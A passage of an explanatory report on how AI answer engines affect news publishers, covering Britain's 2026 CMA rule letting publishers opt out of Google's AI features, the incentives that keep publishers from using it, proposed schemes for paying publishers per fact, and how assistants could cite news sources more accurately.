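Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, raise five objections. The most important is that nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort when AI helps them. Doctors, lawyers and engineers may keep learning however good the AI is, because they face legal liability and have licences and reputations to protect, but people without such reasons may not. The effect could therefore be large in some fields and absent in others, and a model with one elasticity for everyone can't represent that variation.

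They also argue that AI can produce general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has added a great deal to what biologists know. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider this possibility in an extension of their model, where knowledge produced by machines keeps the stock of general knowledge above zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. They expect AI to contribute most where a computer can check the results, as in games and mathematical proofs. News is harder because no program can check what a minister said in a private meeting.

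Two of the other objections are weaker. Kallel and El Louadi point out that people have feared every new technology of this kind since Socrates warned that writing would ruin the memory. That record of false alarms is a reason to doubt the next one, but they concede that earlier tools mostly stored and spread people's reasoning, while AI can do some of the reasoning itself. They also say that a cap on accuracy is politically unrealistic because no company wants to make its own product worse. That is a good argument against the cap, but it has no bearing on whether the problem exists.

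Their remaining objection is that the model's two kinds of knowledge are fixed, so it counts the skills people lose but not those they may gain from working with AI. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, also criticizes the model for treating each generation as identical people who disappear before the next one arrives. In reality, older people live alongside younger ones, and Robbins argues that including them would change the conclusion about when knowledge is stable.

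Kallel and El Louadi also suggest how to test the model. If it is right, AI answers should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing, because the systems depend on the same stock of knowledge. If the answers don't get worse over a long enough period, the model's most distinctive prediction is wrong.

### Stack Overflow and Reddit

The closest real example of the model's first step is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The decline has continued since.

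Programmers still have problems to solve, but more of them now ask a chatbot in private. Kallel and El Louadi warn that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, so the fall in public questions doesn't prove that programmers know less. The public still loses knowledge, because the next programmer with the same problem can't read a stranger's chat. AI companies could prevent this loss by training on those chats and passing on what the models learn.

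The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Wikipedia appears to have lost visits to AI Overviews, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that after ChatGPT appeared, popular, recently created articles that resembled its output lost more readers than other articles did. The evidence that people also edited those articles less was not as strong, and a fall in editing is what would reduce the stock of public knowledge.

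Reddit's discussion communities, by contrast, became busier after AI Overviews arrived. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan think this may reflect Reddit's unusual agreement to share its data with Google. The products also differ, since ChatGPT lets programmers avoid posting a question, while a link in an AI Overview can bring a new person into a discussion.

Both cases differ considerably from professional journalism. Programmers post on Stack Overflow unpaid, after solving a problem they had anyway, as in the model. Reporters attend a trial because somebody pays them to, so they won't stop just because they could ask a chatbot. The comparison fits newspaper readers better, since they send in corrections, tips and questions that show editors what an article left unclear. A reader who asks a chatbot about a figure that looks wrong may never tell the newspaper, but nobody seems to have counted readers'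 messages to newspapers before and after chatbots became available.

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews link less often to small sites, so most local newspapers probably don't share Reddit's gain. More comments also don't necessarily mean more facts, because a discussion of a council's decision usually starts with somebody's report of the meeting.

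## The British rule that lets publishers leave AI summaries

Until 2026, a publisher losing readers to Google's AI Overviews could not keep its pages out of them without giving up something in ordinary search. Google used one crawler to collect pages for both the search results and the summaries, so a site that blocked it disappeared from both. Google noted in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that its older controls over extracts also applied to AI Overviews. However, a site that used them to forbid extracts lost the lines of text under its headlines in the ordinary results.

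On 3 June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI features while staying in the rest of search. The CMA calls this a world first. Few publishers seem to have opted out so far, mainly because a publisher that opts out alone loses some visits while the summary still appears.

### What the CMA found

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA give a firm "strategic market status" in a digital activity where it has substantial and entrenched market power. The CMA can then set rules, called conduct requirements, for how the firm behaves in that activity. It doesn't have to show that the firm broke the law, but it must consult and show that a rule will achieve its aim without disproportionate costs. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. Google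 handles more than 90% of British searches, according to PPC Land.

The CMA proposed the publisher rule in January 2026 and imposed the final version, its first conduct requirement, in June. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that publishers had too little choice over whether Google used their pages for AI, knew too little about how it used them, and could not rely on getting proper credit. "Publisher" here means anyone who puts content on the web, so Skyscanner, Trainline and Yelp answered the consultation alongside the BBC and the Financial Times. The rule also protects foreign publishers, but only in the answers that Google shows to people in Britain.

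### What Google has to do

Google must let publishers withhold their pages from training, including fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model for a particular job. It must also let them withhold their pages from grounding, Google's word for using retrieved pages to write or check an answer. The CMA's draft rule left out fine-tuning for search, and publishers objected that Google could get around an opt-out by training its models on their articles instead of retrieving them. The final rule covers fine-tuning for search, though Google does not have to remove what its models have already learned.

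Google may not rank a site that opts out lower in ordinary search results or display it differently there, and the CMA added a clause against retaliation in other countries. Google also may not pay another company to crawl the site. It may still use open datasets that anyone can download, even if they contain the site's articles. Many publishers consider this a loophole.

The table shows the main duties and Google's progress.

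| Duty | Deadline | Google's progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let a site, or one folder of it, leave the AI features in search | 3 December 2026 | Control open to sites worldwide since 31 August |
| Let publishers withdraw single pages | 3 March 2027 | Not yet available |
| Let publishers refuse training and fine-tuning | 3 December 2026 | Uses Google-Extended, an older control |
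| Show publishers how often their pages appear in AI features and how often people click | 3 December 2026 | Appearances since June, clicks by 1 December |
| Credit sources clearly, with links | 3 December 2026 | More links inside answers |

The date for the worldwide opening comes from *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The CMA does not seem to have said yet whether Google met the December deadline. Google must also send the CMA compliance reports every six months for the first year, then annually if the CMA is satisfied.

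The duty to give credit is looser than the others. Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute content clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach it. The draft would also have required Google to publish figures on how factual its answers are. The CMA dropped this because the requirement would have applied only to Google, putting it at a disadvantage and leaving nobody able to compare it with its rivals. Google must still explain how it checks its answers. The CMA also refused to require a complaints procedure for misattributed work, because Google's index holds several billion websites. According to the CMA's one-page summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*, Google only has to explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution.

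These attribution duties apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode but not to the Gemini app, which had by far the worst sourcing in the European broadcasters' test. The rule would let CBC withhold its articles from Gemini, but it would not require Google to correct an answer that credited CBC with a view it never published.

### Why leaving alone doesn't pay

Suppose a page gets 100 clicks from a set of searches when Google shows no AI summary, and 60 when it does. About 5 of the 60 come from the link in the summary, and the rest from the ordinary results. These numbers are illustrative but close to the results of the experiment that removed AI summaries.

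If the publisher leaves, it loses the 5 clicks and gets 55. It doesn't get back the 40 clicks that the summary took, because Google still writes a summary from other sites. Google tells website owners on its help page, *Search generative AI control*, that content from other sites will still be available and "may appear similar to yours". The lost clicks come back only if so many publishers leave that Google stops showing summaries on some searches. The table gives the average result for a publisher that stays and for one that leaves.

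| Share of these searches on which the summary disappears | Publisher stays | Publisher leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 55 |
| One in nine | 64 | 60 |
| Half | 80 | 78 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

If the summary disappeared from one search in nine, publishers that had left would be back at the 60 clicks they get today, and if it disappeared from more, they would gain. But a publisher that stayed would do at least as well in every row of the table, because it would get the same recovered clicks and keep its links in the remaining summaries. It would probably do better than the table shows, since it would have fewer rivals for those links. Each publisher therefore benefits most if the others leave and it stays. An agreement to leave together would solve the problem, but competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to.

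The number of clicks a site loses by leaving AI summaries varies. Some readers who would have clicked on the link in the summary will find the same page in the ordinary results, so the loss may be less than 5. The site whose withdrawal Southern described estimated that AI features supplied 21% of its clicks, and its clicks from ordinary listings may have risen after it left.

Google has begun placing its Top Stories box inside some AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal reports that NewzDash, which tracks news in search results, found this in about 17% of the British cases it examined, and never saw a separate Top Stories box on the same page. NewzDash's Shehata thinks a site that opts out will probably lose its place in the embedded box. Google has not confirmed this, and NewzDash has not published its sample size. If Shehata is right, a newspaper that opts out could also lose visits on breaking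 news, the only kind of story for which search traffic has held up.

The illustration works differently for a publisher that no other site can replace. If a local paper is the only one to report on a council meeting and it withdraws the report from AI summaries, Google has nothing to summarise, and the paper could get all 100 clicks. The advantage lasts only until another site rewrites the report and leaves its own version available to Google. The CMA's ban on obtaining articles by other routes would not stop that.

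From March, page-level controls should help by letting a newspaper withhold an exclusive from the summaries while leaving in its ordinary stories, which rivals' coverage would replace if they were withheld. Google told the CMA that such controls would need constant recrawling and give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA saw no evidence of the extra crawling and kept the requirement, but gave Google three more months to build the controls.

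### Waiting for the click data

Nobody seems to have published a count of the publishers that have opted out. Most publishers quoted in the press were waiting. Abu-Fadel recounts that Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns Trusted Reviews, told an industry reporter that "everyone is holding off". The Economist had not tested the control either. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), its reports from June showed publishers how often their pages appeared in AI features, in which countries and on which devices. The reports did not include the number of clicks. Phil Andraos of Reuters said in Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* that with enough data, "we could make that decision very quickly".

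Google added the click data by 1 December, two days before the deadline. It said that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features have a higher click rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a group of websites that was not a representative sample and found that most did not have a higher click rate in AI features. Pages on every site appeared more often in AI search features than in an earlier period, and the click rate fell on most sites. The gap between visibility and clicks was widest in Discover, where AI features made up a large part of publishers' visibility and a much smaller part of their clicks.

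In the illustration, the new figures would show the publisher the 5 clicks it gets from summaries but not the 40 it has lost to them. Wilson-Beales makes the same point about real sites, where the reports show how many clicks a site would risk by opting out but not how many readers it has lost to AI. A publisher that decides from these reports alone will nearly always stay in the summaries.

Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine company Bauer Media, fears that hardly any publishers will use the opt-out and that Google will present this as proof that they are content. The illustration supports his worry, because publishers in it would stay in the summaries even if all of them wanted the summaries gone. Low use of the opt-out therefore can't show that publishers accept them. The CMA plans to monitor how many publishers opt out, but it will also look at traffic and at payments from Google.

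### Bargaining power, payment and separate crawlers

The CMA responds to the dilemma by arguing that the right to leave strengthens publishers in negotiations, even if they seldom use it. How much it strengthens them depends on how much Google would lose if they left. Google would lose very little if one general news site left, because it can show a competitor instead. A large group of publishers, or a single publisher with exclusive material, could bargain harder.

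Google seems to have found a way to reduce even that pressure. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers that sign Google's new AI deals can't opt out, and cites a New York Post story that Google had threatened to exclude from its pilot deals any publishers that left AI Overviews. A company that pays for content understandably wants to use it, but a publisher that left for a few months to show what its articles are worth would give up the chance of payment. The CMA intends to treat deals between Google and publishers as a possible sign that the rule is working, but deals on these terms would be weak evidence of that.

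Some respondents to the consultation, among them the Daily Mail's owner DMG Media and the consumer group Which?, wanted the CMA to speed up work on fair terms, including payment. It has promised further measures "if needed", and repeated this after Google announced in May that it would build AI further into search.

Many publishers and the internet company Cloudflare preferred crawler separation, which would require Google to use one crawler for search and another for AI. Publishers could then block the AI crawler themselves instead of relying on a setting that Google operates. The CMA accepted that this would be about as effective as the controls but judged it more expensive for Google and for the websites that would have to serve both crawlers. It also argued that someone would still have to check how Google used the pages it collected. Google called separation an extreme remedy.

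Forrest and others object that the rule leaves every site in the AI features until its owner takes it out. With an opt-in, Google would have to persuade publishers to join. Will Hayter, who runs the CMA's digital markets work, said the debate was overblown and Google could in principle comply either way. The default probably matters more than Hayter suggests, because many owners of small sites never change such settings, and an opt-in would leave their pages out of the summaries. An opt-in would weaken the dilemma but not remove it, because each publisher would still be tempted to join once enough others had.

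Publishers also complain that they must opt out of all the AI features or none. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, raised this in the autumn. Some publishers might want to opt out of only AI Mode, because people click on fewer websites there. The CMA decided that separate switches would make the choice too complicated. Google argues that AI Mode and AI summaries increasingly work as one, and this has become more true since it joined them.

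Google says that pages from a site that opts out can't be used as input for an answer, so the opt-out does more than hide links. It does not cover training, which publishers control separately through Google-Extended, and neither control affects models that have already learned from the articles. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for websites, called the opt-out "nonsensical" and wanted a way to stop Google's AI from drawing on a site at all, a criticism that is partly mistaken because the opt-out does keep a site's pages out of the input for answers.

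Google's main objection is that the CMA is restricting it more heavily than its closest AI rivals. The rule does bind only Google, but publishers could already block OpenAI's crawlers without losing their place in Google's results, while blocking Google's crawler meant losing it.

### Brussels and the American courts

The European Commission's antitrust investigation, opened in 2025, covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the use of YouTube videos to train AI, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The Independent Publishers Alliance had complained to the Commission that year that AI Overviews cost publishers readers and income, Columbia Journalism Review reported. In July 2026, after Google announced its opt-out, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use the control, what would lead them to use it and what they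 thought of the merger of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Answers were due on 28 August. In *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, Stanciuc (2026) described the Commission in early September as still working out whether the control gave publishers a meaningful choice.

In the United States, publishers have gone to court. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025, arguing that the company uses its power in search to make publishers supply material for its AI answers. The case was still under way in June 2026, according to Digiday. Jason Kint, who heads Digital Content Next, hopes the courts will order Google to give publishers a real choice over AI training, since they have already ruled that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search.

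These cases could go further than the British rule, because a court can award damages for past use and the Commission can fine a company that breaks competition law. They are also slower, because somebody has to prove that Google broke the law. The CMA imposed its rule less than eight months after designating Google. Forrest worries that other regulators will now copy the British opt-out, with its gaps, and consider the problem solved. Judging by its questions, the Commission has not yet done so.

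### If many publishers left

The effect on readers would depend on which publishers left and how many. Losing one large outlet would probably do little harm, since Claude did well in the Stanford test without citing the BBC. If many publishers left, engines would lose the independent reports that let them detect when one source is wrong. In the earlier example of an engine that follows the majority of five independent reports, cutting the number of reports to three would raise the error rate from about 4.8% to about 6.6%.

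The selection of sites that stayed would also be skewed. A newspaper that depends on visits has a reason to leave, but a political group or state propaganda network that pays for its own articles does not. Google might replace the missing sources with such sites, with rewritten copies, or with reference pages that are good but out of date. Readers would have no sign that the better sources had gone, because a summary shows only the pages it cites. Google could also show fewer summaries on news and public affairs, as it already does for breaking stories, which would be safer for readers than a confident answer from poor sources.

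Readers who seldom open a link would lose something if the summaries disappeared. Some would instead ask ChatGPT, which the rule does not cover and which would send publishers few visits. But people in the experiment were just as satisfied without AI Overviews, so the loss might be small for most of these readers.

Over a longer period, the CMA expects publishers with more control to keep more of their traffic and income, and so produce more and better material for everyone, including people who read it in a summary. It says the benefits could be very large but can't put a precise figure on them. They depend on publishers using the control or gaining from the threat to use it. The CMA also expects that Google could make up for lost content by paying for it. It made that point about fine-tuning, where a missing article matters little, but the point is stronger for news because archives don't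 cover the latest events.

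## Paying for reporting when nobody clicks

Publishers get few clicks from AI answers, and a publisher that opts out alone gets even fewer. If visits no longer cover the cost of reporting, AI companies could pay publishers directly, and some now do. They can pay for access to an archive, for each page a crawler fetches, for each link an answer shows or for each fact it uses. The choice of method matters because reporting a story costs much more than rewriting it, and most of these methods pay the rewriter at least as well as the reporter.

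### A marketplace for facts

Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, propose a marketplace that pays for individual facts and pieces of commentary, which they call "lego blocks". The fact that Iran attacked container ships in the Strait of Hormuz is a news block, and an analyst's opinion of the attack is a commentary block. The researchers argue that the article is the wrong unit to pay for because an AI answer uses only parts of it. Eight of the 15 work at Microsoft, which is building a marketplace for publishers' content.

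As soon as a crawler finds an article, a language model splits it into blocks and attaches each comment to the event it concerns. Software then merges blocks with the same meaning into one index entry, which lists every publisher that carried the block and when each published it. When someone asks a question, the engine retrieves articles as usual, but the model reads their blocks instead of their full text and marks the ones it uses. The system then looks up those blocks and divides a fee among the publishers listed, so a publisher can earn money even if the engine never retrieved its article.

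Mobius and colleagues compare three ways to divide the fee. Under the first, Equal, each block in the answer is worth the same amount, and the publishers that carried it split that amount equally. Under Provenance, the whole amount goes to the publisher that carried the block first. Completer pays publishers for being indispensable, on the assumption that an answer with a missing block is worthless.

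All three follow from one formula. Imagine a reader who goes through the publishers one at a time and learns only from blocks she has not seen before. A publisher's share of the fee is the average, over the possible reading orders, of

u((c + a)/n) − u(c/n), where u(x) = x^α.

In this formula, n is the number of blocks in the answer, c is the number the reader already knows when she reaches this publisher, and a is the number the publisher adds. The exponent α sets how much she values a complete answer. At α = 1 every block counts the same, and at α = 2 half the blocks are worth only a quarter of the full answer. With α = 1, the formula gives the Equal rule if the reading order is random and the Provenance rule if it follows the order of publication. With a random order and a very large α, it gives the Completer rule. Each rule is a version of the Shapley value, a method from game theory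 that pays the members of a group according to what each one adds.

### One story, three publishers

Suppose a local paper, the Herald, discovers that a council has agreed to sell a park, and for how much. A national site rewrites the story and adds a property expert's comment. An aggregator rewrites it and adds nothing. An answer engine fetches all three articles and uses three blocks: the sale, the price and the comment. It links to the national site and the aggregator but not to the Herald, much as Perplexity Pro linked to copies of the Texas Tribune's articles. The table shows how each scheme would divide a 90-cent fee.

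| Payment | Herald | National site | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per crawl, at one price per page | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Per citation | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Per block, Equal | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Per block, Provenance | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Per block, Completer | 0 | 90 | 0 |

Only Provenance pays the Herald more than the sites that copied it. Equal pays the national site most because only that site has the expert's comment, while all three publishers have the two facts. Completer gives the national site everything because only it has all three blocks needed for a complete answer. Payment per citation depends only on which links the engine chooses. If the engine had linked only to the Herald, the Herald would have received all 90 cents.

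Provenance needs accurate publication times. If the aggregator's page shows only a date, a crawler may record the time as midnight, so the aggregator would appear to have published before the Herald and would collect the Herald's 60 cents. Treating everything published on the same day as a tie avoids that mistake but gives the same result as Equal.

### Tests on news of the Iran war

Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on 1,994 questions about the war between the United States and Iran, all put to a major search engine within one hour on 28 June 2026. The prototype wrote an answer that cited at least one block for 1,974 of them. The articles came from 1,375 publishers. The researchers classed 137 of these as premium, meaning established outlets with large newsgathering operations.

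On average, a cited news block appeared at 35 publishers and a commentary block at fewer than six. If 35 outlets carried a fact, the publisher that broke it would receive less than 3% of that fact's value under the Equal rule and all of it under the Provenance rule. The table compares the two rules using the publication times the crawler stored.

| | Equal | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Premium publishers' share of all payments | 41.9% | 49.6% |
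| Their share for news blocks | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Their share for commentary blocks | 47.7% | 52.0% |
| Ten highest-paid publishers' share | 23.2% | 34.6% |
| Publishers with a cited block that receive nothing | 0% | 34.6% |

Equal pays premium publishers better for opinion than for reporting, because other outlets copy facts more than opinions. Provenance largely removes that difference, but under it more than a third of the publishers would earn nothing and have little reason to join. With other ways of handling incomplete publication times, premium publishers' share under Provenance ranges from 46.3% to 49.1%, at least four percentage points more than under Equal. The researchers doubt that a shift of this size would transform publishers' incentives to invest.

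The researchers also found that the whole gain went to American premium outlets, whose share rose from 20.1% to 28.7%, while premium outlets elsewhere lost slightly. The articles came from a search product aimed at Americans, which may partly explain this. One specialised information site rose from 95th place under Equal to fourth under Provenance. They don't believe it broke the news, and think its recorded times were misleadingly early. Only a third of the premium publishers' pages had an exact publication time, compared with 58% of other publishers' pages.

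The index has to cover far more than the pages retrieved for one question. When the researchers counted only those pages, 86% of the cited blocks each seemed to come from only one publisher, and premium publishers received almost the same share under every payment rule. An engine that calculates payments from its retrieved pages alone therefore can't distinguish a scoop from a rewrite. Building the larger index costs money, but it makes answers cheaper to write because the model reads each shared fact only once, which shortened its input by 54%.

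Even with perfect timestamps, Provenance rewards the outlet that published first, even if another outlet found the facts. If the Herald spent a month on the park story and held it for a final check, a rival that heard about it could publish an hour earlier and take the payment. The study also tested only one heavily covered story and does not address how large the fee should be. If the fee is tiny, even a fair division would not pay for a reporter.

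### What AI companies pay now

Most of the publicly known money comes from flat licensing deals between one AI company and one news group. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a deal worth up to $50 million a year that lets Meta use News Corp's content in its AI products. Indian press reports put OpenAI's deal with the publisher of the Times of India at about $5 million a year and its deal with the Indian Express Group at $3 million.

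New deals were still appearing in November 2026, although Pachal had written in October that the big agreements seemed to be slowing (*AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, 2026). Anthropic paid the Associated Press, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Meta signed a multi-year agreement with the magazine company Condé Nast, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Apple offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, some of them local, on terms it did not disclose, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

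A flat fee gives a publisher predictable income, but it doesn't rise when the publisher breaks a story. It encourages new reporting only at renewal, and only if the buyer values that reporting. Such buyers may be becoming more common. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 licensing deals by September, told The Media Copilot (*What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026) that training is fading from them. A company that wants articles for today's answers has more use for fresh news than one that wants an archive to train on.

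Publishers can also charge bots for each crawl. Pachal describes TollBit, a company that lets a site set the price and says more than 7,000 publisher sites have its technology. Cloudflare began offering a similar charge in 2025, but switched in July 2026 to paying publishers only when their content contributes to an answer. A study by the marketing company AirOps helps explain why buyers prefer to pay by use. It found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved reached its final answers. Pachal objects that pages an engine reads but does not cite can still shape an answer.

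Publicly listed prices per page are low. Exa, a company that crawls the web and sells the text to AI developers, charges $1 for 1,000 full pages. At that rate, a million articles would cost $1,000. A Financial Times executive said that one trial account had tried to open about a million of the newspaper's articles in eight hours. The head of innovation at the magazine publisher People Inc. complains that brokers of crawled text take content for free and resell it.

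Google is testing usage-based payment in what it calls the AI contribution pilot. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google pays when a publisher's content "significantly" contributes to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Publishers see a monthly sum but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* says that publishers in its marketplace will set their own licensing terms and receive usage reports. Neither company has said publicly that it pays more to the outlet that broke a story.

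Other schemes share revenue. Perplexity promised publishers 80% of the revenue from its Comet Plus subscription, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). ProRata, which builds AI search boxes for publishers' own sites, pays publishers half of its advertising revenue, split according to how much of each answer came from each publisher, the Reuters Institute reports.

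The newest scheme is the Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that grew out of a standard for stating licence terms to crawlers. According to its launch statement, quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026), it includes more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms. Yahoo became the first licensee in November 2026, for its answer engine Scout. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays a single fee linked to its revenue, but the collective would not disclose the amount. The consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, but no AI company has agreed to this.

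The collective divides the fee based on how an answer uses the content and whether it credits the publisher, according to an extract from Guaglione's article that Deck (2026) posted on Nieman Lab. In the example, this would probably favour the national site, which the answer links to, over the Herald.

### Bargaining power and dependence

Small publishers seldom get flat deals. Madhav Chinnappa, who worked at Google for more than a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Threatening to opt out of AI answers gives a small publisher little leverage, and suing is expensive, though more than 30 American local newspaper companies have sued OpenAI and Microsoft together.

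Publishers can also negotiate as a group, and Denmark has gone furthest. One organisation represents almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the extracts in their results. But when the Reuters Institute described its work, neither it nor any individual Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI. Bargaining together stopped OpenAI from choosing one Danish publisher and ignoring the rest, but it didn't make OpenAI pay, and the organisation announced a lawsuit against the company in February 2026.

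The Internet Licensing Collective is open to publishers of all sizes, though it needs larger licensees than Yahoo Scout to raise their income much. Other publishers have joined SPUR, a coalition whose British founders include the BBC and the Financial Times. SPUR sets common standards, but members make their own deals. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports its expansion in October.

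Payment also doesn't bring readers. Agarwal and Sen point out that a licence fee may replace lost advertising income, but not the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber or to learn what readers want. ProRata's search box avoids some of this loss because the reader stays on a publisher's site. Perplexity's Jessica Chan told Axios that relying on search traffic had its own drawbacks, because it rewarded publishers for clickbait. A publisher with steady fees could stop chasing clicks, but it would then depend on the company paying them, which Agarwal and Sen see as another risk.

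That risk is greater when the publisher can't check the calculation, as in Google's pilot. Publishers could use the block index to inspect their own blocks, the rivals that carried them and the recorded times, and to dispute mistakes. But the AI company could still reduce the total fee.

### Gaming the payments and choosing the sources

Every payment method gives somebody a reason to cheat. Under Equal, the aggregator in the example could copy the story onto four more sites. If the index counted each site as a separate publisher, as it did in the test, the aggregator's income would rise from 20 cents to about 43, and the Herald's would fall from 20 to about 9. Under Provenance, those copies would earn nothing, but a site could earn money by inventing a fact, since nobody else could have published it earlier. Mobius and colleagues acknowledge that the index records who published a claim, not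 whether it is true, but reply that fabricated news is a tiny fraction of what people read.

That deals with invented facts better than with partisan sites. The Kalamazoo Beacon, whose stories all concerned one candidate, could earn the full value of any true statement that no other publisher carried. A marketplace could exclude such sites, but someone would then have to decide which publishers count as news.

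Payment may also change which sources an engine uses. If the Herald charges for each crawl and the aggregator doesn't, the engine can get the same two facts for free from the aggregator. The block marketplace avoids this because the fee for each answer is fixed, so the engine saves nothing by choosing a free copy. Flat deals could lead the engine to favour publishers the company has already paid. Nobody seems to have compared an engine's sources before and after a deal. In the Tow Center's test, though, a deal did not guarantee correct citations.

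### Whether the money has paid for reporting

No published study seems to show that licensing income has paid for more reporting. Companies rarely disclose the amounts, and a fee that goes into general revenue could pay for reporters, debts or dividends. Business Insider, Vox Media and USA TODAY Co. were among Microsoft's first marketplace partners, and all three made cuts or sold parts of their business in 2026. The fees evidently did not make up for their other losses, but the cuts might have been deeper without them.

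Licensing could also change what publishers report. David Buttle, a consultant who works on SPUR but was speaking for himself, told the Reuters Institute that publishers should produce more analysis and opinion and perhaps less straightforward reporting of events, which AI systems could get from newswires. If they did, more answers would rely on the same few agencies' accounts, and a mistake by one agency would reach more people.

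The block index could help measure these changes because it records which publisher first carried each fact. Researchers could count the new facts each publisher contributed before and after a deal, and compare the counts with those of publishers that had no deal. They would need more reliable publication times than Mobius and colleagues had.

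## What an assistant could be built to preserve

Payment affects what publishers can afford to report, but what a reader sees in an answer depends on how companies design their assistants. Alongside their audit, the European broadcasters published *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), in which Hicham Yezza and James Fletcher of the BBC and Dorien Verckist of the EBU describe a good answer to a news question. Such an answer has accurate facts and quotations and gives enough context, including how certain a claim is. It also separates opinion from fact, attributes the opinions, and gives sources that a reader can open and check.

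The rest of the toolkit lists 38 ways assistants fall short, 14 of them related to sourcing, with examples from the audit. The list reflects the standards of public broadcasters, and it doesn't show how common or harmful each fault is, how to fix it, or what a fix would cost. Companies could address most of the faults with a few design changes, some much cheaper than others.

### Links that support the sentence

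The most obvious change is to put a link to the supporting article beside each claim. The toolkit's examples show how links can fail. Gemini gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK links to NRK articles that had never existed, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed them. More links don't necessarily help. Perplexity listed 19 links under an answer about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them in the text.

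Before showing an answer, a company could check each claim against the linked page and delete any that fail. This seems feasible, because a language model seldom mislabelled claims when it did the same check on finished answers in the Washington University audit of AI Overviews. Answers would take longer and cost more to produce. The check also wouldn't catch errors in the linked page itself.

Few readers would use the links. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, a third of people said they consistently click through from AI search answers, while 28% said they rarely or never do. In a British survey for AOP, the publishers' trade body, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). Recorded clicks are rarer still. In the experiment that removed AI Overviews, users clicked on a cited source about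 three times for every 100 Overviews.

A small share of readers can be enough to find a mistake. At three clicks per 100 summaries, 100,000 summaries containing the same error would lead to about 3,000 visits to the cited pages. Other people benefit only if the readers who notice the error can report it and the company then corrects it for everyone.

### The outlet behind a fact

In an answer to RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, Perplexity attributed its account of events to RTBF itself, although the articles it cited came almost entirely from news agencies such as AFP. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the Los Angeles fires, but this was the view of Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Naming the original source would credit the people who did the work and show readers that three outlets carrying the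 same AFP report amount to one source.

Crediting the outlet that first reported a story adds a few words to an answer, but the company needs a record of who published what and when. The index that Mobius and colleagues built for their payment marketplace could supply that record, although many of its publication times were imprecise. An assistant could write "first reported by" when the times are clear and otherwise list the outlets without ranking them.

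Source names matter because readers seem to judge an answer by the outlets it cites. In the AOP survey, for which the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in Britain, more than 90% trusted an answer that cited a source they trusted completely (Reeves, 2026, *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*). About 25% trusted an answer that cited a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and about 10% trusted one that cited a source they distrusted completely.

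AOP represents publishers, so the result serves its interests. The survey also shows only that the two kinds of trust are correlated, and some people may trust everything more readily. If the outlet's name does create some of the trust, crediting an outlet falsely is worse than leaving out the credit. CBC's name would then have made Gemini's claims about what CBC had reported more believable than they should have been.

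Trust in an outlet doesn't reliably lead people to read it. Almost half of those who trusted a source completely or somewhat said they would click on at least one link, but 32% of those who trusted it completely said they would stop at the answer. The survey also found that 37% of people did not know that AI tools sometimes invent information or sources. People who don't know this have little reason to check whether a newspaper published what an answer attributes to it.

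### Moving the summary down the page

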